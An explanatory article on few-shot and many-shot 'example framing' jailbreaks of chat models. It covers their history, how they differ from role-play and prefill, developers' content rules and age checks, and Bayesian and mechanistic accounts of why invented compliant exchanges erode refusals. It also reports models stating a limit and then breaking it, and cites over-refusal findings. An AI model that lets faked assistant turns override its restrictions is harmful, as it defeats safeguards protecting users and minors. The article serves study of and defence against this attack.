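# Few-shot example framing as a way around content restrictions in chat models

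## Example exchanges, chat models and refusals

Example framing is a way of prompting a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The prompt opens with one or more invented exchanges in which a user asks for something the model's developer prohibits, such as an erotic scene, and an assistant provides it. The actual request comes last. A model that refuses the request without the examples will sometimes fulfill it with them, even though the model itself is unchanged.

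### What a chat model receives

Underneath, a chat model is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) gives the standard construction, in which the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

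The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A system that has learned the factors on the right can generate text as well as score it, by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

Developers fit conversation into this scheme by marking where each user and assistant turn begins. The model then continues the text from the start of the assistant's next turn. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns of this kind. In the first edition of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) noted that the application, not the model, always sets the role of a message. Anthropic's programming guide, *Using the Messages API*, adds that the company's interface normally keeps no memory between requests. The programmer sends the full conversation every time, and the assistant turns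 in it need not have come from Claude. This has ordinary uses, but it also lets anyone with programming access insert replies that the assistant never gave.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once, and instructions, earlier turns, pasted documents and example exchanges must all fit inside it. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post announcing research on prompts with very many examples, the window was about 4,000 tokens (the length of a long essay) at the start of 2023, and some models accepted a million or more by April 2024.

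Chat models decline requests because developers train them to; next-token prediction alone doesn't make them do so. This refusal training uses fine-tuning (further training on chosen sample answers) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) to teach a model to turn down certain requests. Restricted content is text the model should not write, whether always or only by default. A direct request is a single message that openly asks for such content, with no examples. Some laboratories also keep models without refusal training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues used one to write the example exchanges for *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the full paper behind Anthropic's post. Their "helpful-only" model was tuned to follow instructions but never trained to be harmless, which shows that training can make a model able to write restricted content without making it disposed to refuse.

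### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains three labeled product reviews: one praising a kettle ("positive"), one complaining that a suitcase lost a wheel ("negative"), and one praising a lamp ("positive"). A fourth review, about a raincoat that leaks, has no label. A capable model will write "negative". It infers from the examples that the task is to sort reviews by mood and that the answer should be a single word, although the prompt states neither.

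This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or a manner from examples in the prompt. The word "learning" can mislead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that the model's parameters stay frozen after training and that one can view the process as a form of pattern completion. If the next prompt omits the three reviews, they no longer affect the model's output.

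*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, established the vocabulary for these prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Usage has shifted as context windows have grown. In work on restricted content, "few-shot" now suggests a handful of examples, and "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds.

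Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write the general form as the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, followed by a new input x. Each y is the output for the x before it, and the model has to produce the missing final y. In the review example, the inputs are reviews and the outputs are labels. In example framing, the inputs are requests for restricted content, the outputs are an assistant's compliant answers, and the final x is the request the prompt's writer wants answered. Each pair is called an example exchange, or shot.

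The review examples all belong to the same task as the final item, but Wei and colleagues point out that their example exchanges may be unrelated to the final request. In every exchange the assistant goes along with what the user asks, and the model may pick up that behavior. Examples are useful in ordinary work for the same reason. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and advises programmers to vary them so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns.

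One measure of the effect is the attack success rate, the share of test requests that get a restricted answer. The figure depends on how replies are judged. A check that looked only for refusals would count a rambling, useless reply as a success. For one test set, Wei and colleagues searched each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot", had a second model assess its harm, and had a person settle any conflicts.

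The other measure is the negative log-likelihood of a particular answer, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. An answer with a probability of one in two scores 0.69 and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, so a lower score means a more probable answer. Anil and colleagues use this measure for trends because it can show a change even while the model still refuses almost every time. When they plot it against the number of examples, they get a falling curve, and a defence can act on either its intercept (the level where it starts) or its slope (how fast it falls).

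In discussions of defences, a classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation as allowed or not. Over-refusal means declining a request that the rules allow, and it is the usual result of a defence that is too sensitive.

### Four techniques that resemble it

People who write about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its developer's rules) often discuss several methods together. Distinguishing them is useful because a defence against one may not work against another.

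The best-known way around a chat model's restrictions is to tell it to play a character. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) classify the "Do Anything Now" prompts that circulated on Reddit as "cognitive hacking", in which the prompt sets up a situation where the restricted answer seems warranted. Such a prompt specifies who is speaking and leaves the model to work out what that character would write. Example framing instead supplies finished answers, with no need for a character or story.

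A user can also lead the model over real turns, starting with a mild request and asking for a little more each time. The model wrote every assistant turn in that conversation and could have declined at any point. With example framing, somebody else wrote the assistant turns, so the model has not yet agreed to anything. The text itself may not show this difference, though. The programmer normally resends the whole conversation, so a faked history and a genuine one can reach the model as the same string of tokens.

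Then there is prefill, which means writing the first words of the model's reply. If the last message in a request has the assistant role, Anthropic explains, the reply continues directly from it. A prefill is a fragment of an answer to the actual request, while an example exchange contains a whole answer to some other request. Anthropic has since treated the two very differently. From the Claude 4.6 models on, Anthropic rejects requests that end in a prefilled reply, but assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation still work as before. Removing prefill therefore left the route for example exchanges open. (An older relative, prefix injection, puts the desired opening words into the user's message as an instruction.)

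Describing a style without showing it is the most ordinary of the four. Someone who asks for a limerick "as crude as a sailor would tell it" is making a direct request that includes a description of the style. In the GPT-3 paper's terms, this is a zero-shot prompt, an instruction with no demonstration.

### Two hard cases

A novelist pastes three of her own love scenes into a chat and asks for a fourth in the same style. The model surely uses in-context learning here, and the three scenes may well affect how explicit the fourth becomes more than any adjective would. But this is not example framing, because she truthfully presents the scenes as her own work and nothing in her prompt shows an assistant complying with a request.

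That verdict is a little uncomfortable, because her prompt would have qualified if she had presented the same three scenes, unchanged, as an assistant's answers to three earlier requests. The exact wording of the labels does not seem to matter much either. Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant tags in their prompts with "Question" and "Answer", and the examples still worked. This suggests, though it does not prove, that a model would respond to both versions of the novelist's prompt in much the same way, even though the definition covers only the version that attributes the scenes to an assistant.

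The novelist may not have asked for restricted content at all. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi summarises a later edition of OpenAI's rules. It classes erotica as sensitive content, which is acceptable in appropriate contexts, and lets the model transform such material when the user supplies it. A fourth scene is new writing, so the permission to transform would not obviously cover it. She would do better to argue that her novel is an appropriate context.

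A forum moderator might paste in twenty insults, each labelled "abusive" or "banter", and ask the model to label some more. This prompt has the same form as the product reviews and, like them, is not example framing, even though it is full of language that a model might decline to produce. The insults are the inputs and the labels are the outputs, so the model only has to continue labelling. If the pairs ran from label to insult, the prompt could meet the definition, provided that the developer's rules restrict such insults and the prompt presents them as an assistant's replies. A classifier that only counted offensive words would treat both prompts alike, leading to over-refusal of the moderator's request.

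### Where the idea came from

The moderator's prompt is close to the first published example, which comes from a May 2023 paper by Rao and colleagues, who coined the name "few-shot hacking". Their prompt labels a kind sentence as negative and a demeaning sentence about women as positive, then asks for the label of another harmless sentence. The false labels are meant to make the model misclassify that sentence, and none of the examples shows an assistant granting a forbidden request. Rao and colleagues define few-shot hacking as any input whose examples aim to misalign the model, which is broad enough to include example framing, but their own example only targets classification.

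Wei and colleagues described the version with a compliant assistant in an October 2023 paper and called it the "In-Context Attack". They offered it as an alternative to automated searches for a string of characters that breaks the model, which take hundreds of passes through it, and to handwritten jailbreak templates, which are rigid. Example exchanges are in plain language, and an attacker can reuse them from one request to the next. Wei and colleagues tested up to 20 examples, developed a theory of why a few might be enough, and also tried placing examples of refusals in the prompt as a defence.

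Anthropic published its many-shot work on 2 April 2024. Anil and colleagues credit Rao's group with proposing the short version and Wei's with studying it, and they chose the term "many-shot" because "few-shot" suggests a short prompt. Their prompts contained up to 256 invented dialogues, sent as a single query. The new element was length. Anthropic reported that the model still refused after a handful of dialogues but often did not after a very large number. The basic method required API access because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history.

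Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing a working attack on its own product. First, it had found the weakness hard to fix and wanted more researchers working on it. Second, it had already shared the details confidentially with academics and competing developers, and it hoped to foster a culture of sharing such exploits openly. Third, the attack was so simple, and short versions of it already published, that others would probably soon discover the long version. Fourth, it judged that models at the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks but that future models might, so it wanted the problem worked on before then. Anthropic had also put some mitigations in place on its own systems before publishing.

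The argument from simplicity is the easiest to check, and it is well supported. Two papers from 2023 were already public, and going from twenty examples to two hundred took little more than a longer context window. The confidential briefings are a weaker argument for publication because, although they gave competitors time to prepare, they also let them start on a fix without a public paper. Anthropic's reassurance about catastrophic risk was based on the models of spring 2024 and does not apply to later ones.

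## What counts as restricted text, and for whom

Whether a love scene written for a novelist counts as restricted text depends on the developer's rules. Developers ban some text no matter who asks or why, most clearly sexual content involving minors. They ban other text, such as instructions for building a weapon, because the information could help someone do serious damage. They withhold the rest only by default, and the default can change with the audience, purpose and product. This last group includes most erotica about adults and most vulgar language.

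OpenAI sorts content in nearly the same way. As thezvi summarises its rules, "prohibited" content is the first kind, "restricted" content the second, and "sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore, the third. (OpenAI's "restricted" is narrower than the usual sense of restricted content, which takes in all three.)

### The absolute ban

OpenAI's first class covers only one kind of content. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes the company's statement that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". The ban extends to translating or summarising text that the user supplies, which OpenAI permits for the other two classes. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models are not exempt. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells them never to use its services to sexualise anyone under 18.

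Besides refusal training, OpenAI removes abuse material from its training data to keep models from developing the ability to produce it. Example exchanges can only elicit what a model is able to write, so if the filtering works, it should withstand them better than a trained refusal does. Outsiders can't easily tell how well it works.

In November 2026 OpenAI added consequences for users who request CSAM. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that these users will see a warning and lose access to their accounts for 24 hours. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reported instead that ChatGPT ends the conversation, but that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and has set no standard period. The measures cover only personal accounts on the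 web and in the mobile apps, although the ban also applies to business and education workspaces, voice mode and the desktop apps.

### Dangerous information

A ban on dangerous information protects third parties, so the requester's age and motives matter little. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) allows no "good cause" exception, so the model should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate.

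The model may, however, translate, summarise, classify or correct text the user already has, provided that it adds nothing disallowed and fills in no missing steps. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has a text gains little from a translation, which many other tools could produce. It lists content moderation as a legitimate use, so a moderator should be able to have the model label twenty insults.

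### Who can change a default

For the third kind of restriction, the important question is who can lift it. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, come second, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model) and then from users. Guidelines come last, and even an implicit cue can override them. The October 2025 rules on erotic and vulgar text fall into four of these levels.

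| Text | Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and insults aimed at a protected group, such as a race or religion | Root | Nobody |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | OpenAI |
| Gratuitous abuse of an individual | User | A developer or user, by asking explicitly |
| Swearing | Guideline | A developer or user, even by implication |

Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for swearing. The model should roast a short, balding professor who asks for it, but it should not write taunts for a pupil to use against a gay schoolmate, and no developer can change that. Hateful content doesn't fit neatly into the threefold scheme, because nobody can switch the rule off but context still matters. For example, the model may quote a line of extremist propaganda to explain what is wrong with it.

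OpenAI's first rules, from May 2024, listed erotica, extreme gore, slurs and "unsolicited profanity" together, Quartz reported at the time. Even then, a user could ask for a song lyric with a curse word in it.

The default for erotica is much firmer than the one for swearing. Under the October 2025 rules, a company that runs a site for romance writers cannot enable explicit scenes, because the rule is set at a level that the company cannot override. The rule has exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, but it is unclear how much latitude "artistic" gives fiction. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply is a story that stays suggestive without becoming graphic. Being fiction is therefore evidently not enough to qualify for the exception. The sample does not show where the line falls between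 the train story and the novelist's request.

Under this ranking, messages in the assistant role have no authority, and OpenAI instructs the model not to let even its own earlier messages change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. On paper, then, an invented history in which an assistant writes erotica gives no permission to write more. Swearing, however, is covered by a guideline, which contextual cues can override. A user who supplies a few exchanges that contain swearing may have shown the model what tone she wants, and a model that matches it has arguably broken no rule.

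All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI itself cautions that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### The adult mode that has not arrived

OpenAI has talked about relaxing the default on erotica since 2024. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, and said the company should treat adults like adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026), an OpenAI executive moved the launch in December to the first quarter of 2026. Near the end of that quarter, a spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was postponing it again to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving intelligence and personality. OpenAI still wanted to release an adult mode but gave no new date.

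It still had none in early September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian regional newspaper, which added that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica remained in force. So when ChatGPT declines to write an explicit scene for an adult, it is applying a default that its maker has said it means to relax. That default is very different from the ban on sexual content involving minors, even if the two refusals look alike.

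### Adults, teenagers and guesswork

A separate default for adults requires a way to identify them. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. A machine-learning model estimates whether a user is under 18 from account age, hours of activity, patterns of use, conversation topics and the user's stated age. ChatGPT moves suspected minors to a stricter experience, and adults moved there by mistake can leave by verifying their age with an outside service.

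On 18 August 2026 OpenAI turned that experience into a named product, ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. It is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for certain accounts, not a separate model. OpenAI says that its general rules still apply to teenagers and that the under-18 principles clarify how to apply them. On sexual text, the principles are much stricter than the adult default. The model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay with a minor, even if it is not graphic.

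Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for children, tested these protections for its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September, to compare replies from before and after the launch. Most of the test accounts had a stated age between 13 and 17.

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay request in the set, both before and after the launch. It was less consistent with borderline prompts. It turned down "I want to kiss you" but played a partner when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" In violent roleplay, it sometimes stated a limit and then ignored it. In one case, it declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself with a gun, then began narrating that scene in the next sentence.

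Age prediction did worse. Testers posing as young adolescents opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They mentioned puberty, middle-school homework and locker combinations, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved an account to the teen experience. If adult mode arrives and depends on the same prediction, this failure would matter most, though the promised check for "verified" adults could catch minors the prediction misses.

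Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable" risk, but mainly for other reasons, including parental alerts that did not arrive and weak referrals for teenagers in crisis. Robbie Torney, who directs the organization's AI programs, told Dupré that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). The before-and-after comparison is the weaker part of the study, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. The age-19 result does not depend on that comparison, but it comes from a handful of accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, over a single week.

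### How models answer plain requests

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) tested how four chat models responded to 20 romantic or sexual requests in April and May 2025. The requests were divided into four levels, with five requests in each, ranging from a sunset together to graphic description. The sample requests mostly ask the model to play the user's girlfriend. Lai scored each reply from 0, a complete refusal, to 4, direct or strongly implied sexual activity.

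Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including one to plan a romantic date. OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with romantic requests and redirected more explicit ones towards romance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered freely at the two mild levels, gave mixed answers at the third and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, sometimes saying it would keep things respectful and then writing the sexual passage anyway. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 with Claude, 1 with GPT-4o, and 4 with both Gemini and DeepSeek.

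Lai acknowledges that twenty requests is a small sample, and the scoring has at least one inconsistency. Lai cites DeepSeek's answer to the eleventh request as an example of explicit engagement but gives it a 1, the score for a polite refusal. The requests also ask the model to act as a companion more than to write a story. Claude refused all 20, but its standard refusal offered help with other creative writing, so the results don't show that it would have refused the novelist.

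*Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated each prompt and counted how often the model accepted it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental accepted sexual prompts 54.07% of the time on average, and ChatGPT-4o 37.04%. Both models accepted one mild prompt in 90% of trials, but Gemini accepted an explicit one in only 6.67% of trials and ChatGPT in none. Acceptance rates for prompts about violence and drugs were higher, at 71.90% and 68.57%, so on this test set both models restricted sexual text more.

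Acceptance rates don't show when a model complies but attaches a warning. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), which examines how six models discuss restricted books, therefore labels refusals, warnings and hesitant phrasing separately. A manual check of a tenth of the replies agreed with the automatic labels 94% of the time. A model could reasonably discuss an explicit book but decline to write one, since discussing it is an easier request.

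The evidence for newer models is thinner. Novelcrafter's *NSFW Model Testing Details* records informal tests from June 2026 by a company that makes writing software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was surprisingly permissive with adult material in general but restrictive with anything sexual. xAI's Grok 4.3 summarised the scenes instead of writing them, unlike earlier versions. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, resisted bigotry and insults, accepted violence and occasional swearing in dialogue, and wrote sexual content when the prompt spelled out what to include. A vendor's impressions are weak evidence, but the GPT-5.5 result fits OpenAI's stricter default for erotica.

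These results give the baseline for judging example framing, and it varies widely. If a model already writes a mild love scene in nine trials out of ten, a prompt full of example exchanges that gets the same scene has not bypassed any restriction. An attack success rate for erotic text means little unless the researchers also report how the same model answers the same requests without examples.

### One scene, several verdicts

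Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, ChatGPT may translate an explicit scene between two adult characters for an adult who pastes it in. It should not write the scene in response to a bare request, but it may write something comparable where an artistic or scientific context makes that appropriate. On a 15-year-old's account, it should refuse to act out even a tame version in the first person. If either character is sixteen, it may not write or translate the scene for anyone, whatever the context.

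Apart from that last case, whether a text is restricted depends on who is reading it, for what purpose and through which product, rather than on the text itself. The model often has no access to these facts. OpenAI notes that when a business builds on its models, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, let alone how old that person is. This makes erotic and vulgar text harder to block accurately than text that is dangerous whoever reads it, whether the request is made directly or framed with few-shot examples.

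## How examples change what a model writes

Example exchanges do not change a model's weights, so any effect they have must occur while the model processes the prompt. Researchers explain this effect in two main ways. Some treat the examples as evidence about what sort of conversation the model is continuing. Others compare processing them to a brief round of fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt. Both accounts have been formulated mathematically, but each does not easily fit some experimental results.

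### Examples as evidence

A person reading a transcript might be nearly certain at first that the assistant is someone who declines improper requests, rather than someone who answers everything. One answer to an improper request would make the reader less certain, and several more would remove that certainty.

Wei and colleagues apply this reasoning to a chat model. They write the model's distribution over possible texts, P, as a mixture of two sources:

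P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P_H is a harmful source, P_S is a safe one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the harmful source. Safety training makes λ small. Wei and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect λ to be exactly zero, because language is complex and the training text contains toxic material. The two sources are a mathematical device and need not exist as separate parts of the network.

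The theory rests on three assumptions:

- Requests carry no information. Both sources give any request the same probability, so only the answers count as evidence.
- Each source ignores the earlier conversation. Whatever examples came before, the harmful source gives the same probabilities to its possible answers, and so does the safe one.
- The sources are distinguishable. When the harmful source gives its preferred answer to a harmful request, that answer is more than e^Δ times as probable under the harmful source as under the safe one. Here e is about 2.718, and Δ is a positive number that sets the minimum strength of the evidence in each example.

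Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence, does the rest. The odds in favor of the harmful source start at λ/(1 − λ), and each compliant example multiplies them by more than e^Δ. As the odds grow, the model's answer to the final request comes to resemble what the harmful source would write. Wei and colleagues' theorem gives a number of examples that is enough:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

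In this formula, k is the number of example exchanges and ln is the natural logarithm. Wei and colleagues rate the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, and the tolerance ε is how far the model's average rating may fall below the harmful source's.

The figures below use invented values of λ and Δ, which do not describe any real model. The tolerance is 0.1 throughout.

| Minimum evidence per example | Examples needed if λ is one in a million | Examples needed if λ is one in a billion |
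|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 | 17 | 24 |
| Δ = 0.1 | 169 | 238 |

In the top row, each example answer is at least 2.7 times as probable under the harmful source. At exactly that ratio, and with λ at one in a million, 14 examples make the odds roughly even and 17 make them about 24 to 1. Suppressing the behavior a thousand times more strongly requires only seven more examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of λ and ln 1,000 is about 6.9. In the bottom row, each answer is only about 11% more probable under the harmful source, so the same thousandfold suppression requires 69 more examples.

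So a developer who makes a behavior a thousand times rarer may gain very little if each example is informative. Reducing Δ would help more, since halving it doubles every number in the table.

The bound shows that k examples are enough under the assumptions, but fewer may also work. This is because Δ is a minimum that real examples may exceed, and because a reply can be plainly unacceptable well before its average rating comes within a tenth of the harmful source's. A developer therefore can't use the formula to certify that a model is safe with up to 16 examples.

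Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved a related and more general theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). In their framework, if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behavior, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more probable. The prompt does not have to contain example exchanges. The theorem gives no practical way to find such a prompt, whereas Wei and colleagues describe a particular kind of prompt and count the examples in it.

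Wei and colleagues' second assumption, that each source does not depend on the conversation, is their weakest. It implies that examples can only shift weight from one fixed source to the other. But a model that has just read ten answers in rhyming couplets will probably rhyme the eleventh, which a fixed source could not do in response to the examples. The assumption also implies that the topic of the examples doesn't matter, as long as the answers are equally distinguishable, and that every example counts fully as new evidence, even the twentieth near-copy of the first.

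### Evidence that counts for less each time

Later Bayesian work keeps the odds and drops the full credit. In the model of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the logarithm of the odds after N examples is

b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting value (well below zero for a behavior that training has suppressed), γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. With α at zero, every example adds the same amount, as in Wei and colleagues' theory. With a larger α, each one adds less than the one before. The discount reflects the power law that other researchers had already found in the effect of longer contexts.

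This makes suppression somewhat more useful to the developer than the simple theory implies. In another invented case, 40 examples bring the odds to even when the behavior starts at a probability of one in a million. Lowering that starting probability to one in a billion raises b by half. Without a discount, the number of examples needed also rises by half, to 60. With α at 0.5, it rises to 90, which is still a small increase for a thousandfold reduction.

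Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. For each persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the chat model would say a given statement. The prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in character. The probability of an in-character answer rose slowly at first, then quickly around the halfway point, and then levelled off. The formula produces the same S-shape because a steady rise in log-odds changes a probability most when the odds are near even.

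They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed for the same effect, and steering away from it increased that number. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. The formula also did well on a task that used financial sentences with switched sentiment labels, which are similar to the false labels in Rao and colleagues' original "few-shot hacking" prompt.

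The fits are impressive, but they describe average behavior, and their parameters were estimated from the same kind of data. The language models had seven to nine billion parameters, and the main tests needed only a "Yes" or a "No". Writing a vulgar monologue or an explicit scene involves hundreds of successive choices, and the experiments don't show that one pair of odds applies to all of them.

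A Bayesian model can also be used to study what safety training changes. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, so the researchers knew the correct starting weight of each source. Fine-tuning the models on a modest amount of data from one source strongly shifted the weights towards that source but did little to the models' knowledge of the other four.

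They found a similar pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Tuning gave unsafe behavior a lower starting weight, but enough examples still brought it back. In Wei and colleagues' terms, tuning reduced λ but left Δ largely unchanged, and reducing λ helps a defender less than changing Δ would. This interpretation relies on parameters fitted to a single real model, so it is suggestive at most.

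Arora and colleagues tested their Bayesian curve against three non-Bayesian ones on seven chat models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. All four fitted about equally well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A curve that matches a model's behavior is also weak evidence about the process inside the model. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave, and do not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian learners.

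### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied the model's internal representations, which are long lists of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes a prompt. The last token's representation largely determines what the model writes next.

Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful example exchanges before the same harmful request. Each time, they recorded the final representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba. To visualize the results, they reduced the representations to two dimensions, choosing the axes from a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts without examples.

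After one example, the request still lay among the harmful prompts, in the region where these models refuse. Each larger number of examples moved it closer to the harmless prompts, and after 16 it lay among them. The wording of the request stayed the same, so the preceding examples must have caused the movement.

Chen and colleagues explain this drift as temporary fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer computes a gradient for each example, the direction in which changing the model's weights, θ, would most quickly make the chosen answer less probable, and then moves the weights a small step the opposite way. With N examples, gradients g₁ to g_N and a step size η, the new weights are

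θ′ = θ − (η/N)(g₁ + … + g_N)

Now let Z(x; θ) be the representation of a request x in a model with weights θ, and let J describe how that representation responds to small changes in the weights. If the step is small enough, then

Z(x; θ′) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N) J(g₁ + … + g_N)

This is a first-order approximation, so it keeps the part of the change that is proportional to the step and drops terms in the square of the step and higher powers. It treats the total change as the sum of small shifts, one from each example. If reading the examples had the same effect as taking this step, the orderly drift would be easy to understand.

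Chen and colleagues' expansion does not prove, as they claim, that processing the examples moves the representation in the direction of a fine-tuning update. Their equation defines the shifted representation as the result of a gradient step and then works out where that step leads. They don't derive the step from the model's reading of the examples, and rely instead on earlier research that rewrites the effect of context on a layer as a small change to the layer's weights. That rewriting works for any context, and it does not by itself show that the change points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the examples would.

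The approximation also doesn't explain the drift well. It is most reliable for very small movements, but 16 examples moved the request from one region to the other. The formula also averages over the N examples, so 16 similar ones would move the representation no further than one would, unless the step size grew with N.

The drift deserves attention, even if the explanation is only an analogy for now. The drift also fits the evidence account. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, adding examples and pushing the activations in a chosen direction had interchangeable effects, so one would expect some drift in a model that is becoming more likely to comply. A better test of the fine-tuning account would be to train a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its representations shift the same way.

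### Induction heads

Neither account identifies which parts of the network let examples change the output. One candidate is the induction head, a type of attention head that continues patterns. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves whatever followed it, so after "salt, pepper, salt" it makes "pepper" more likely.

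Anil and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a simplified model built around an induction head. Early layers gather the information in each example at its last token. One head then averages these summaries, and later layers use the average to answer the final question. In this model, extra examples help by making the average steadier and don't push harder in the harmful direction, unlike the accumulating drift that Chen and colleagues describe. The expected success rate approaches its limit along a curve similar to those Anthropic measured in real models. Anthropic left testing this mechanism to future work, so the role of induction heads in example framing remains a hypothesis.

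### What the examples teach

These explanations leave open what the model has learned by the time it reaches the final request. Part of what it has learned is who is speaking. In one experiment, Anthropic replaced the user and assistant tags in ordinary conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of the new tags came to match those of the real ones. This happened even when the conversation opened with the assistant's turn, though the model reversed the roles at first. This helps explain why example framing still works when the tags are replaced with "Question" and "Answer".

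In Anthropic's topic-mismatch experiment on Claude 2.0, the examples apparently had to be varied but did not have to include the forbidden topic. The final requests all concerned deception, such as spreading conspiracy theories. Example exchanges from the discrimination category alone failed to make the model comply, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples on deception itself.

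The evidence account can explain this with a small change. Answers about discrimination alone are compatible with an assistant that is prejudiced but otherwise well behaved, while answers about weapons, fraud and discrimination together are much better evidence for an assistant that will answer anything. Wei and colleagues' mixture contains only one harmful source, so it cannot represent the prejudiced assistant. It would need at least one more source for each topic. The lesson about suppression might still hold after that change, but the number of examples needed would then depend on which topics they cover.

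When Anthropic repeated the test with each of its four categories as the target, mismatched examples were less effective than matching ones in most cases, although they became steadily more effective as their number grew. Varied examples made up for the missing topic in the deception test, but only partly in most of the others.

Examples can also teach a model a tone when none of the requests are forbidden. In another test, Anthropic showed Claude 2.0 harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, paired with abusive replies, and the model answered further harmless questions abusively. Since nobody had asked for insults, this looks much more like the imitation of tone that programmers rely on when they supply examples for ordinary work than like a model learning that it may agree to improper requests. Imitation is probably also the better description for vulgar text, which is largely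 a matter of tone.

### When harmless text works as well

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) question whether the content of the examples matters much. They tested several sizes of Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They shuffled the order of the examples and repeated each experiment five times.

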